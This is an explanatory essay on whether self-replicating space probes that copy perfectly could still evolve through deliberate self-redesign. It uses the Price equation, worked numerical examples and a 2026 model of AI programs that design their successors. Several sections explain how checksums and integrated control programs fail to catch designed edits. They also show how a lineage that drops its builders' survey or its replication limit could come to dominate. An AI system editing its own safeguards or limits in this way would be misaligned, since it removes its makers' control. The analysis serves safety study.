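# Can self-replicating probes evolve if they copy perfectly but redesign themselves?

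## What a self-replicating probe copies and what it can change

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from the materials it finds in one star system and sends them on to others. Nobody has built one. J. D. Bernal proposed the idea in 1929, according to the historical survey *More Recent Developments*. Much of the later interest in it comes from the fact that a civilisation would have to build only the first probe or two, because each new star system would supply the raw material for the next ones.

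In a 1980 paper, later published in Catalan as *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler assumed stars five light years apart, a cruising speed of a twentieth of the speed of light, and a century for each probe to build its daughters (the probes it makes and launches). On those figures, the probes would fill the galaxy in about 4 million years, with about 20,000 generations from one edge to the other. The space engineer Alex Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), puts the number at only 24 generations, over roughly a million years.

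Self-replicating probes that reproduce for thousands of generations might evolve, as living things do. The fear is that some lineage, meaning a probe and all its descendants, will change into one that reproduces without limit. Engineers usually reply that evolution requires copying errors, and that machines can copy a probe's blueprint, the digital instructions for building and running it, almost without error. But a probe that can turn unfamiliar rock into spacecraft may also be able to rewrite its blueprint on purpose and pass the new version to its daughters. If copying is perfect, can selection among these deliberately altered designs still produce a lineage that reproduces without limit?

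### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), described how a machine could reproduce at all. He imagined a reservoir full of floating elementary parts, about a dozen kinds, and a machine made of those same parts. It has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description it receives;
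- a controller, C, which tells the other two when to act;
- an instruction, I, which is the description itself.

The controller first has A read the instruction and build the machine it describes. It then has B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new machine, and releases the machine. A, B and the controller together form a machine called D. If D contains an instruction that describes D, it builds another D with a copy of that instruction inside, and the new D can do the same.

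Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its blueprint in two ways, as the history *From Idea to Reality* explains. A constructor interprets the blueprint to build the new machine, and a copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, much as a photocopier duplicates a page. The blueprint therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself. If it did, that description would also have to be described, and so on forever.

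That second use allows both faithful copying and heritable change, meaning change that passes from parent to daughters and on to later generations. The copier only has to match marks, whatever they mean, so it copies an altered instruction as accurately as the original. Von Neumann did not want a copier that worked for only one approved text, because he wanted machines whose descendants could become more complicated than their ancestors.

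Von Neumann also saw that most alterations would be fatal, because offspring usually fail to reproduce if the part of the instruction describing D changes. So he considered an instruction for D plus an extra machine, F. If F becomes F′, the lineage continues but makes a different by-product. This division is less clear for a real probe. Von Neumann's parts float about ready for use, whereas a probe has to mine and refine them, so its ore-handling equipment is part of what it reproduces with. A successful change to that equipment affects how many daughters the probe leaves.

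### The dispute over mutation

Tipler argued that we are alone in the galaxy because if another civilisation had ever existed there, its self-replicating probes would be here by now, and they are not. One objection is that civilisations might not launch probes for fear of losing control of them, since a faulty copy might lack the program that keeps it under control. Tipler's main remedy was to integrate that program so closely with the rest of the probe's programming that if it failed, the probe could not reproduce. He added that probes could found colonies of the builders' own species, which could destroy any probes that escaped control, and that a civilisation might accept an independent probe as a fellow intelligent being.

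In their 1983 reply to Tipler, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build such machines, according to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). A mutated probe might attack its makers' home world, or reproduce without limit and convert the matter of the galaxy into more probes. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made a similar objection in a letter in *Physics Today*'s *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982). "These machines will mutate, just as life does," he wrote, because no template guarantees a perfect copy and cosmic rays will keep striking the stored program. Ellery, in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), judges that neither Sagan nor Tipler clearly won the argument.

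Tipler's side has the stronger argument on copying errors alone, though. Wiley points out that a simple checksum might be enough to stop any mutant from becoming a working probe. A checksum is a short number computed from a long file, and it almost certainly changes if the file is damaged. With a checksum of 256 binary digits, a randomly damaged blueprint has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of producing the right number. Wiley estimates that exploring the galaxy would take around 100 billion (10¹¹) copies. Even if all of them were damaged, the expected number to pass the check would be about 10⁻⁶⁶.

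Wiley's other comparison is weaker. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of probe replications, and many people never get cancer. Wiley therefore argues that the whole galactic mission should carry about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk. This assumes that a cell division and a probe replication are equally risky. It also leaves out that a tumour dies with its patient, while a runaway lineage could spread through the rest of the galaxy.

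The strongest form of the claim relies on the brittleness of machines as well as on error checking. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004), held that a self-replicating system of nanomachinery need not be capable of evolution at all, and that making it capable would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Living things tolerate small changes because a long series of small changes made them. Engineered machines tend to be brittle, so a random change to one component stops them working. Evolution needs heritable differences, which in a line of machines come from copying errors. On this argument, the twenty-thousandth generation is the same machine as the first, because checks remove nearly all the errors and the machines with the remaining errors stop working.

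In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann pointed out a problem with the checks. One can always build a second machine to check the first and correct its errors, but then nothing checks the second, and adding a third or a fourth still leaves the last one unchecked. Even if engineers solved this problem, the argument would still be weak in its account of where heritable differences come from.

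### What natural selection requires

Freitas and Merkle report that, for the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, a unit of evolution must multiply, show heredity (like produces like), and vary. When the heritable differences affect survival or the number of offspring, natural selection follows. Replicators that multiply and show heredity but never vary are only units of selection.

Selection can act on probes that copy perfectly, as long as their designs differ. Suppose two civilisations launch one probe each, and one design leaves three daughters per generation while the other leaves two. After ten generations, the first has 59,049 probes in its newest generation and the second has 1,024. The first design has higher fitness, meaning that it leaves more successful daughters than the other, and selection has raised its share from half to about 98 per cent. But the winning design never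 improves, because no new variants arise for selection to favour. Perfect copying therefore prevents *cumulative* selection, in which small advantages arise one after another over many generations and build on each other, unless something else supplies new variants.

Selection requires only differences that pass to offspring and affect how many offspring there are, and it works the same way whatever produced those differences. The usual wording obscures this, as when Freitas and Merkle describe variability as "inexact heredity", which suggests that variation must come from copying errors. In organisms it largely does, apart from the variation produced by sexual reproduction.

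Pavel Luksha's classification, also in their book, helps distinguish the two ideas. It classifies machines by how far they differ from their immediate parent and, separately, from the founder of the line. Luksha thought it only theoretically possible for a system to move away from its original state and then reproduce its new state exactly, and he could not see what mechanism would produce this. A probe that redesigns itself once, and whose descendants then copy the result without error, would be an example.

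### Three sources of difference

Three separate things can make a daughter probe differ from the machine that first carried its blueprint's ancestor, and only one of them is what people normally mean by mutation.

Copying errors are unintended differences between the parent's blueprint and the daughter's copy. They can occur when a cosmic ray flips a digit or a writing head skips. Error correction uses stored redundancy and checks to find and repair them.

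Manufacturing defects can reproduce without changing the blueprint. The nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, gives the example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds likely to have the same error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced technology, compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while the DNA stays intact. A checksum on the blueprint can't reveal such a defect because the file is correct, so finding it requires measuring the arm.

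Designed changes are deliberate edits to the blueprint, by the probe or its controllers, which the copier then duplicates faithfully. The checks fail to catch these changes for a different reason. A parent with blueprint P computes its checksum and sends both to the daughter under construction. A checking device recomputes the checksum from the copy that arrived, and construction continues only if the two checksums match. If the parent edits P into a new version, Q, before it starts, it sends Q with a checksum computed from Q. The copy arrives intact, the checksums match, and construction continues, because the procedure compares the copy only with what the parent sent and never with what the founders wrote.

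Each probe could carry an unalterable checksum of the original blueprint and build only from a blueprint that matches it. This would block all designed changes, including useful ones, so the probes would have to use their original design in every environment. Some proposals fall between this and unrestricted redesign. They limit which edits are allowed, for instance by protecting a fixed core of goals and replication limits while leaving the rest open to change.

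Brittleness gives no protection here either. Freitas and Merkle present Yudkowsky's argument that random damage is unlikely to turn one working machine design into another, because engineered designs lie far apart, whereas a conscious designer can leap between them. A probe that redesigns its daughters is a conscious designer. It can change the wiring, connectors and furnace settings together and test the result before building it. Freitas and Merkle were writing mainly about factory replicators on Earth, which should keep producing the same design forever. They warn that safety falls when replicators can learn from their surroundings and pass versatile memories to their offspring, both of which an interstellar probe may need to do.

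### A probe in a metal-poor system

Von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) gives the general reason a probe would need to change its design: it is meaningless to call a machine good or bad, fast or slow, without saying where it operates. Solar panels that suit a Sun-like star may produce too little power near a dim red one. Temperature affects lubricants and electronics, and a crane designed for an asteroid would buckle on a large moon. The astronomer Frank Drake objected in the *Physics Today* letters that a probe's factory would have to cope with many kinds of planetary surface, many of which nobody could predict. Tipler answered that the probes would avoid planets and mine asteroids and comets, which ought to orbit every star. That would reduce the variety but not remove it, since by Tipler's own account some asteroids are mostly iron and nickel while others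 are rich in hydrocarbons.

Suppose a probe arrives at a metal-poor system. (Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal.) The shortage matters because these probes need many different elements. Freitas and Merkle report that Robert Freitas's inventory for a self-replicating starship included 84. Suppose also that copper is the scarce element here, and that the probe can extract only enough of it to build two daughters of the standard design before the launch date.

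The probe could adapt itself. It might sift more rock, run its furnaces longer, or strip copper from equipment it no longer needs. All this may help it finish its daughters, but the daughters receive the old blueprint and leave with the old wiring. Nothing heritable has happened. Under von Neumann's scheme changes to a machine's body stay with that body, since the copier reads only the instruction. (Other schemes are possible. *More Recent Developments* describes a model from the 1970s in which Richard Laing had automata reproduce by inspecting their own bodies, so that acquired changes did pass on.)

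The builders might instead have written into the original blueprint an instruction to use aluminium wire wherever copper runs short. The daughters then look different, but they carry the same blueprint as every other probe, so a granddaughter in a copper-rich system goes back to copper. This works for every shortage the builders foresaw. In the discussion of von Neumann's lecture, a participant named Weiss, speaking about the nervous system, questioned whether anyone can really foresee innumerable contingencies and build in a correction for each.

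The remaining option is to edit the blueprint. The probe works out an aluminium design with thicker cables and new joints, tests it, and writes it into the instructions its daughters will carry. Its controllers could also make such edits remotely. Tipler argued, in a passage that *More Recent Developments* quotes, that a probe "cannot become obsolete" because its makers can radio it instructions for the latest devices. He also suggested that probes might develop new technology on site. His probes were guarded against copying errors, but he expected what they built to change.

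Suppose the aluminium design allows three daughters where the old one allowed two. The new probe type is a designed variant, meaning that its blueprint differs from its ancestor's because of a deliberate edit, and it has higher fitness in systems like this one. That advantage may be purely local. If the next star has plenty of copper, the thick cables add mass for no benefit, and the daughters may do worse than unmodified probes unless they edit the blueprint again. The population is therefore changing both because parents redesign their daughters and because different designs leave different numbers of daughters. The Price equation, from population theory, separates these two effects.

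## Selection among designed variants in the Price equation

The Price equation splits any change in the average value of a trait across a population into two parts, one due to unequal reproduction and the other to differences between parents and offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from definitions alone, without assumptions about genes or living things, so it applies to probes unchanged.

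### Deriving the equation

In one generation of probes, let zᵢ be the value of some trait in probe i, such as the share of its resources it uses to survey its star system. Let qᵢ be the probe's share of the generation, which is 1/100 if there are 100 probes. The average of the trait is the sum of qᵢzᵢ over all the probes.

Now take the daughters and credit each one to the parent that built it. If qᵢ′ is the share of all daughters that probe i built, its relative fitness is

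wᵢ = qᵢ′ / qᵢ

A probe with a fitness w of 1 built the average number of daughters, and a probe with a fitness of 1.1 built 10 per cent more. The shares add up to one in both generations, so the average of w is always 1.

The daughters may differ from their parent. Write their average trait value as zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is the difference. The average over all daughters is the sum of qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), which equals the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the parents' average gives

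change = (sum of qᵢwᵢzᵢ − sum of qᵢzᵢ) + sum of qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The part in brackets is the average of w times z, minus the average of z. Because w averages 1, this is the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So the Price equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z̄ is the average of the trait and E means an average over the parents.

Cov(w, z), the selection term, is positive if probes with more of the trait build more daughters and negative if they build fewer. E(wΔz), the transmission term, is the average difference between daughters and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of daughters.

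The equation follows from definitions, so it can't predict anything by itself. Critics whom Gardner cites compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know this. For probes, the equation is useful because it shows which part of evolutionary change perfect copying removes.

If all the probes are identical, z is the same for each of them and can't covary with fitness, so the selection term is zero. This holds even if a collision destroys some probes and others build extra daughters. If copying is also perfect, every Δz is zero, and so is the transmission term. Gardner also writes the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. If the variance is zero, there is no selection, however strongly the trait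 would affect reproduction if it did vary.

### Designed changes in the transmission term

The derivation puts no condition on Δz. It can be large or small, positive or negative, and it can come from a cosmic ray or from a year of engineering work.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the Price equation using the probability that each type of parent builds each type of daughter. A 5 per cent probability that type A builds type B has the same effect on the next generation whether A's copier makes mistakes or A builds B on purpose. Harris calls the transmission term the mutation term, but his algebra doesn't assume that mutation is random.

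Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that DNA copies itself faithfully and mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, so the transmission term in genetics usually averages out to about zero. Selection is then the only plausible cause of steady change in one direction. Nettle contrasts this with the theory of the pre-Darwinian French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, in which organisms change in response to a need and pass the change on. A probe that redesigns its wiring to use aluminium because copper is scarce is a Lamarckian case, and its transmission term doesn't average out to zero because the designer made the change for a purpose.

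The transmission term may also change sign. Harris notes that most biological mutations reduce fitness, so mutation lowers the average while selection raises it. A competent designer who wanted more daughters would also raise the average.

Designed changes also create the variation that the selection term depends on. In a fleet of identical probes that redesign some of their daughters, the selection term is zero in the first cycle, and all the change comes through transmission. The daughters differ from one another, so the selection term can be nonzero from the second cycle onwards.

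### A worked example

Suppose design A launches an average of 2.0 daughters per cycle and uses 20 per cent of its resources for the survey its builders wanted. Variant B uses 12 per cent for the survey, puts the difference into reproduction and launches an average of 2.2. The fleet starts with 90 A probes and 10 B probes, and all the daughters work.

| | A probes | B probes | Mean survey spending |
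|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 90 | 10 | 19.20% |
| Daughters, perfect copying only | 180 | 22 | 19.13% |
| Daughters, if A redesigns 5% of its daughters as B | 171 | 31 | 18.77% |

With perfect copying, the transmission term is zero. B's share rises from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent (22 in 202), and mean survey spending falls by about 0.0007, or 0.07 of a percentage point. The other form of the selection term multiplies the variance in survey spending, 0.000576, by the slope of relative fitness against spending, about −1.24, and also gives −0.0007.

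That change is tiny, but it repeats every cycle. The ratio of B to A starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. B becomes the majority in the 24th cycle and makes up about 93 per cent of the population after 50 cycles, when mean survey spending is below 13 per cent.

Without mutation, average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published this result in 1930, and Harris's derivation includes it. In this fleet, the average climbs from 2.02 daughters towards 2.2 but cannot exceed it.

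If the A probes also redesign 5 per cent of their daughters as B, nine of A's 180 daughters change type. This lowers mean survey spending by a further 0.0036, five times the reduction from selection, because redesign adds five times as many B probes. B would have 20.2 of the 202 daughters if it kept its 10 per cent share. Selection adds 1.8 to that number, and redesign adds nine. If redesign continues at the same rate, B passes half the population in the 8th cycle, compared with the 24th with selection alone.

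Redesign accounts for most of the change only while B is rare. As B spreads, fewer A probes remain to convert. The redesign and selection terms are equal when B makes up half the population, and after that selection contributes more.

Chance could easily hide selection in a fleet this small. If one of the ten original B probes fails before it builds anything, the other nine launch 19.8 daughters in total, and B's share falls slightly despite its advantage.

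Designed changes can also work against selection. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Singers with complicated songs attracted more pupils, but the pupils simplified what they learned. Songs became simpler even though selection favoured complicated ones, because the transmission term was larger than the selection term. The builders of a probe fleet could use the same effect. If they changed more than one in eleven of B's daughters back into A every cycle, B would decline even though it launches more daughters than A. If they changed back only one in twenty, B would rise from 10 per cent to 45 per cent and stay there.

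Nettle ran two other simulations. In one, selection favored simpler songs and pupils copied faithfully. In the other, there was no selection, but pupils simplified the songs they learned. All three simulations produced almost identical curves. Someone watching a fleet's survey spending fall therefore couldn't tell from the trend alone whether selection or redesign was responsible. The difference matters because rules against editing blueprints would stop redesign but not selection among existing variants.

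The Price equation also requires clear parentage. Gardner assigns every offspring to exactly one parent, and Nettle argues that fitness can't be measured when everyone influences everyone else. Probes that build their own daughters meet this condition easily, but they might not if they constantly radio improvements to each other, because a design could then spread through the fleet without its first owner launching any extra daughters.

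### Yudkowsky's conditions

So far the equation shows that selection among designed variants is possible, but not whether it would have much effect. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that people usually skip this second question. Perry Metzger had held that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors pass on their characteristics, and Yudkowsky replied by asking how much selection pressure there would be.

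He listed the conditions evolution needs to produce complex adaptations. Entities must replicate and differ substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce, and the two must stay correlated. Entities must pass down their characteristics accurately over many generations, and newly created individuals must frequently make up a large part of the population. All these conditions must hold through many rounds.

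Corporations don't inherit traits accurately enough for selection to accumulate over many generations. A spin-off company resembles its parent only loosely, and if great-great-grandchildren are not much like their great-great-grandparents, selection can build up over about four generations at most. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread over 768 generations, after which another gene that depends on it can arise.

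Self-replicating nanodevices could copy themselves as accurately as DNA or better, but Yudkowsky thought they would lack the variation that evolution needs. He cited a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the devices' instructions so that one flipped digit scrambles the whole text. The only remaining source of variation would be prion-like assembly defects. He imagined a beneficial defect that cut the time to build a copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in a hundred million.

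Encryption doesn't prevent a probe from redesigning its daughters, since a parent that can read its own blueprint can decrypt it, edit it and encrypt the new version. B's 10 per cent advantage is ten million times that of the imaginary defect. A designer can also reduce the risk that a new variant dies out by chance, by building several copies of it. By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, a single mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and otherwise it dies out. With nine separate copies at those odds, the chance that at least one spreads would be 43 per cent.

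Redesign can damage heredity, though. If every probe works out its survey budget afresh at each star, its daughters' budgets depend little on its own, and the effects of selection on budgets can't accumulate, for much the same reason as with corporations. Copying the blueprint perfectly doesn't help if the next designer replaces the relevant part. Cumulative selection can work only on features that later designers inherit and leave unchanged.

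Yudkowsky also compared the contributions of selection and designers in bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. A new business plan may take thousands of bits to specify, and human intelligence supplies nearly all of them. Whether the company then goes bankrupt adds only a handful. Similarly, in the worked example, B's share rises about ninefold over 50 cycles, which is worth roughly 3.2 bits, far less than it would take to specify a new wiring system.

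This is a good argument that any complicated machinery in later probes would come mainly from their designers, but a much weaker one that selection would be harmless, because three bits can be enough to determine which of several finished designs takes over.

### A replicator without a brake

In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that the conditions might be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but argued that important results could come about without such structures. He gave the example of nanobots unwisely built to replicate until a separate circuit switches replication off. If one nanobot's offspring lack a working circuit, they can multiply exponentially. Bostrom wrote that this requires only "a one-step selection" but that "the results could be dramatic."

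"One-step" here means one heritable change, which still takes time to spread. Suppose a million probes have reached their limit and each replaces itself once per cycle, while one probe has no limit and leaves two daughters. In the first cycle, the unlimited type goes from one in a million to about two in a million, and the change given by the Price equation is almost zero. After 20 cycles, it makes up about half the population without any further improvement.

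Bostrom's argument begins with a mutation, which error correction would probably catch. A designed change would pass the same checks, so his argument is stronger for probes that redesign themselves than for the nanobots he had in mind. Tipler's safeguard, integrating the control program with the rest of the software, also works mainly against accidental changes, since a designer can rewrite both together.

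Still, Bostrom showed only what would follow once such a replicator existed. Some probe or controller has to make the edit, deliberately or as a side effect of another change, and the Price equation does not estimate how often that would happen. Bostrom added a comparison with the economist Robin Hanson's space colonists, among whom a type that starts out very rare could come to dominate the frontier without becoming more complex.

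### How many generations there would be

Time also limits selection, and Yudkowsky thought self-replicating machines would have very little of it because they would use up the available matter within a few generations. After that, selection could continue only if much of the population kept dying and making room. He suggested that once nanodevices had consumed the Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

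A probe population that starts with a single probe and doubles every generation reaches Wiley's figure of 100 billion, about one probe for each star, in about 37 generations. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports a more extreme scenario, in which probes consume the whole galaxy within 150 generations, reach a population of about 10⁴⁷ and then begin to cannibalise each other.

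The counts are very different if a lineage moves from each star to the next. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, assumes one generation for every 5 light years, with 500 years to build a probe and 500 years to travel. A lineage that travels 10,000 light years, a small part of the way across the galaxy, would therefore go through 2,000 generations in 2 million years.

The table gives the factor by which the ratio of the variant to the old design grows as a constant advantage compounds over these spans.

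| Generations | Variant with a 1% advantage | Variant with a 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.4 | 34 |
| 150 | 4.4 | 1.6 million |
| 2,000 | 440 million | about 10⁸³ |

Over 37 generations, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage barely gains, and one with a 10 per cent advantage becomes important only if it starts out fairly common. Yudkowsky's gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through the population, far more than 37. Over 2,000 generations, even a very rare variant with a 1 per cent advantage could grow to make up nearly the whole population.

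The count of 37 can't be right for probes that make short hops, because with stars 5 light years apart, only about 200,000 lie within 37 hops of home. A population that doubles every generation would outnumber the stars within reach by about the 14th generation. To keep doubling until it had visited 100 billion stars, it would have to send its daughters much farther, to places no other probe had reached. The 50 cycles in the worked example have the same problem. If every daughter survived and found somewhere to work, those cycles would produce more than 10¹⁸ probes, about 14 million for every star. The later cycles therefore make sense only if most daughters fail or find their destinations occupied, and if this happens equally often to A and B.

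Most lineages would therefore stop replicating early, surrounded by occupied systems, while those at the edge of the expansion would continue for thousands of generations. The resource limit Yudkowsky describes applies to probes in the interior, but probes at the edge can find new material at the next star.

The edge also magnifies small differences in speed. Under Kowald's assumptions, an ordinary probe needs 1,000 years per hop. A variant that builds its daughters in 450 years instead of 500 needs only 950, so it completes 21 hops by the time its neighbours complete 20. It can then start taking stars that they would otherwise have reached. However, thousands of generations don't guarantee thousands of rounds of selection, because the same kind of advantage has to keep helping at one star after another.

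### Local and transferable advantages

Biologists have a well-developed theory of advantages that depend on place. Kawecki and Ebert (2004), in *Conceptual issues in local adaptation*, describe how natural selection can give each local population traits that help under its own conditions, whatever their effects elsewhere. Plants adapted to soils contaminated with heavy metals are a classic example. The most important cases involve trade-offs, where a trait that improves fitness in one habitat lowers it in another.

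To recognise such an adaptation, Kawecki and Ebert recommend comparing locals with outsiders in the same place. Comparing a population at home with the same population elsewhere mixes up the quality of the organism with the quality of the habitat.

The aluminium probe shows why. In a copper-poor system it leaves three daughters, and the standard design leaves two. Suppose that in a copper-rich system it leaves four and the standard design leaves five. The aluminium probe then leaves more daughters in the copper-rich system than in the copper-poor one, because copper-rich systems are better for building either design. It is still a local adaptation, because it outperforms the standard design only where copper is scarce.

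What happens to it over several hops depends on the mix of systems. Suppose a lineage passes through one copper-poor system and three copper-rich ones, and that redesigning does not itself reduce fitness.

| Design | Daughters in the poor system | Daughters in each rich system | Descendants after four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 5 | 250 |
| Aluminium | 3 | 4 | 192 |
| Redesigns at each stop | 3 | 5 | 375 |

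The aluminium design is fitter at the first stop but less fit overall. In the Price equation, the covariance between aluminium wiring and fitness is positive at one star and negative at the next, which violates Yudkowsky's condition that the correlation persist. A forecast like the one in the worked example requires the design to have the same advantage at every stop.

In this example, the probe that redesigns its daughters each time does best, though one with a standing instruction to use aluminium whenever copper runs short would do equally well. According to Kawecki and Ebert, if organisms could adjust their bodies to suit their surroundings without limits or any loss of fitness, a single genotype with this ability would take over every habitat, and local populations would look different without being genetically different. Similarly, the ability to redesign might spread widely among probes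 while individual redesigns appear and disappear.

Travelling probes are poor candidates for lasting local adaptation. According to Kawecki and Ebert, local adaptation requires limited movement between habitats, and conditions that change over time favour generalists. A lineage that moves to a new star every generation experiences differences between places as changes over time. The closest parallel in their paper is an insect population that lives on a single tree for many generations. It may become closely adapted to that tree, but the adaptation is useless once the tree dies, and insects that colonise a new tree are not expected to be adapted to it. Probes that spent many generations among the asteroids of one system might specialise in the same way, and those that left would have to adapt again.

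Traits that help everywhere, by contrast, tend to spread through the whole species. Kawecki and Ebert note that such a trait may persist even after conditions change and it becomes harmful. By then no individual carries the alternative, and without variance selection cannot remove the trait.

Variant B's smaller survey budget belongs in this group, as long as the survey does nothing to help a probe find ore or avoid hazards. Its 10 per cent advantage doesn't depend on the supply of copper. After four hops through any mixture of systems, B has 1.46 times as many descendants per original probe as A, and the gap keeps growing. The same would be true of faster construction or the loss of a limit on replication. The builders wanted the survey and the limit, but both reduce the number of daughters at every star, so dropping them is an advantage in every system.

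## A mathematical model of machines that design their successors

The Price equation works one generation at a time, so it can't predict where a population will end up when machines design successors that go on to design their own. In April 2026 Kenneth Harris, of University College London, published a model of that longer process for AI programs that write their own successors. He doesn't discuss spacecraft, so applying his results to probes is an inference. But the mathematics depends only on which designs produce which others and how many successors each one gets.

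### A tree of designs

Harris modeled programs that redesign themselves as an endless tree. The founding program is at the root, branches lead to the programs it might design, and further branches lead to the programs those might design. Biologists often picture evolution as a random walk instead, in which mutations are small and later mutations can undo them. Harris thought this picture was wrong for self-redesigning programs, because a successor might have little in common with its parent. In his tree, no branch leads back to an earlier program. Such a return is practically impossible, because the number of possible programs for one terabyte of memory has more than 2 trillion digits. Harris treated even an exact copy as a new program with the same fitness as the old one.

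Each program has a fitness, which is the number of successors per machine, and a set of design probabilities. Suppose ten machines run a program with a fitness of 3, which designs type X with probability 0.7 and type Y with probability 0.3. The next generation then contains 21 of X and 9 of Y. Fitness is an absolute number, like the 2.0 and 2.2 daughters of probe designs A and B, not a figure relative to the average. In Harris's setting, people choose the fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's successors receive, but the design probabilities follow from how the program runs.

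Nothing in the model so far makes fitness rise. In the simplest tree, a single line in which each program designs exactly one successor, fitness could start at 1 and halve with every generation. Selection can't stop the decline, because the population never contains two different designs. Harris concedes that it seems odd for a capable designer to build worse successors, but a temporary loss might be a necessary step towards later success. A probe would have a more ordinary reason to design less fit daughters, because its job is to survey. If it designs each daughter to carry out a better survey than its own, and better surveys take more material, fitness falls.

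### The lineage exponent

Since a poor design can have excellent descendants, and the reverse, Harris needed a measure of long-run success that looks past a program's own fitness. He starts with one unit of a program and calls the size of its whole lineage after s generations Z(s). Each generation multiplies Z by the mean fitness of the lineage's current members. The lineage exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

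which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, because it grows fourfold every two generations. The ordinary average of 4 and 1 would give 2.5, which is too high.

A program's fitness can be lower or higher than its parent's, but its lineage exponent can never be higher, because a lineage contains the lineages of all its members. Suppose one program in a thousand, some way down the tree, founds a line that grows by a factor of 2.1 per generation. The ancestor's lineage includes that line, so in the long run it must grow at least as fast. Because the line starts small, the guaranteed average growth factor is only 1.96 after 100 generations, but it rises to 2.099 after 10,000 and approaches 2.1 in the limit. The first program in the tree therefore already has the highest exponent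 in it, and a redesign can only preserve or lower that exponent.

(Some lineages have no single exponent. If fitness stays at 1 for a while, then at 2 for a vastly longer while, then at 1 for one vastly longer again, the running average never settles. Harris handles such cases with an upper and a lower exponent, the bounds between which the average keeps moving.)

Something very like this happens in bacteria. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived a frozen sample from generation 500 of a long-running experiment. They compared two clones of a type that later took over the population (the winners) with two clones of types that later died out (the losers). At generation 500 the winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the losers, and would have died out within about 350 more generations if that gap had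 stayed constant. To test whether the winners had been lucky, the team restarted evolution ten times from each of the four clones, for 883 generations each time. On average, the winners' descendants finished about 2.1 per cent fitter than the losers'. The losers carried an early mutation that seems to have left them with little benefit from a whole class of later mutations, in a gene called *spoT*, that would otherwise have improved fitness. Mutations in that gene appeared in 6 of the 20 evolved clones descended from the winners and in none of the 20 descended from the losers.

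*An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition among more than 300 wild yeast strains that ran for up to about 720 generations. Every strain that was still common at the end had started in the top 5 per cent for fitness. Potential for improvement may have helped decide between strains that started out nearly equal, but it didn't make up for low initial fitness. It may matter more when designers can make larger changes in one generation than a mutation can. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between the test scores of AI coding agents that edit their own code and the agents' capacity for further self-improvement.

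### When one lineage takes over

Exponents decide which part of a population wins. Divide the population into two groups, and if one has a higher long-run growth factor, its share approaches 100 per cent. (If the growth factors fluctuate, the lower exponent of the winning group has to exceed the upper exponent of the other.)

With growth factors of 2.1 and 2.0, the ratio between the groups rises by 5 per cent each generation, and 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131. Two groups that start out equal therefore make up about 99 per cent and 1 per cent of the total after 100 generations. A group that starts as one in a million makes up only about 0.013 per cent by then, and needs about 283 generations to reach half. Equal exponents don't determine the long-run shares. For example, one line might have a fitness of exactly 1 in every generation, while another has a fitness of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on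 towards 1. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second line shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of generations, so its share goes to zero.

Harris analyzes a tree in which every program designs two types of successor with equal probability, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The founder has a fitness of 1. The first redesign raises or lowers fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, the next by an eighth, and so on. Later changes can never add up to more than the last one made, so there is a ceiling on the fitness of each program's descendants. Harris proves that the lineage exponent equals that ceiling.

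| Path from the founder | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The "up, down" program is fitter than the founder, but it can no longer approach 2, and its share of the population will go to zero. The share of every other lineage that takes even one downward step will also go to zero, and only the lineage that always steps upward keeps the founder's exponent.

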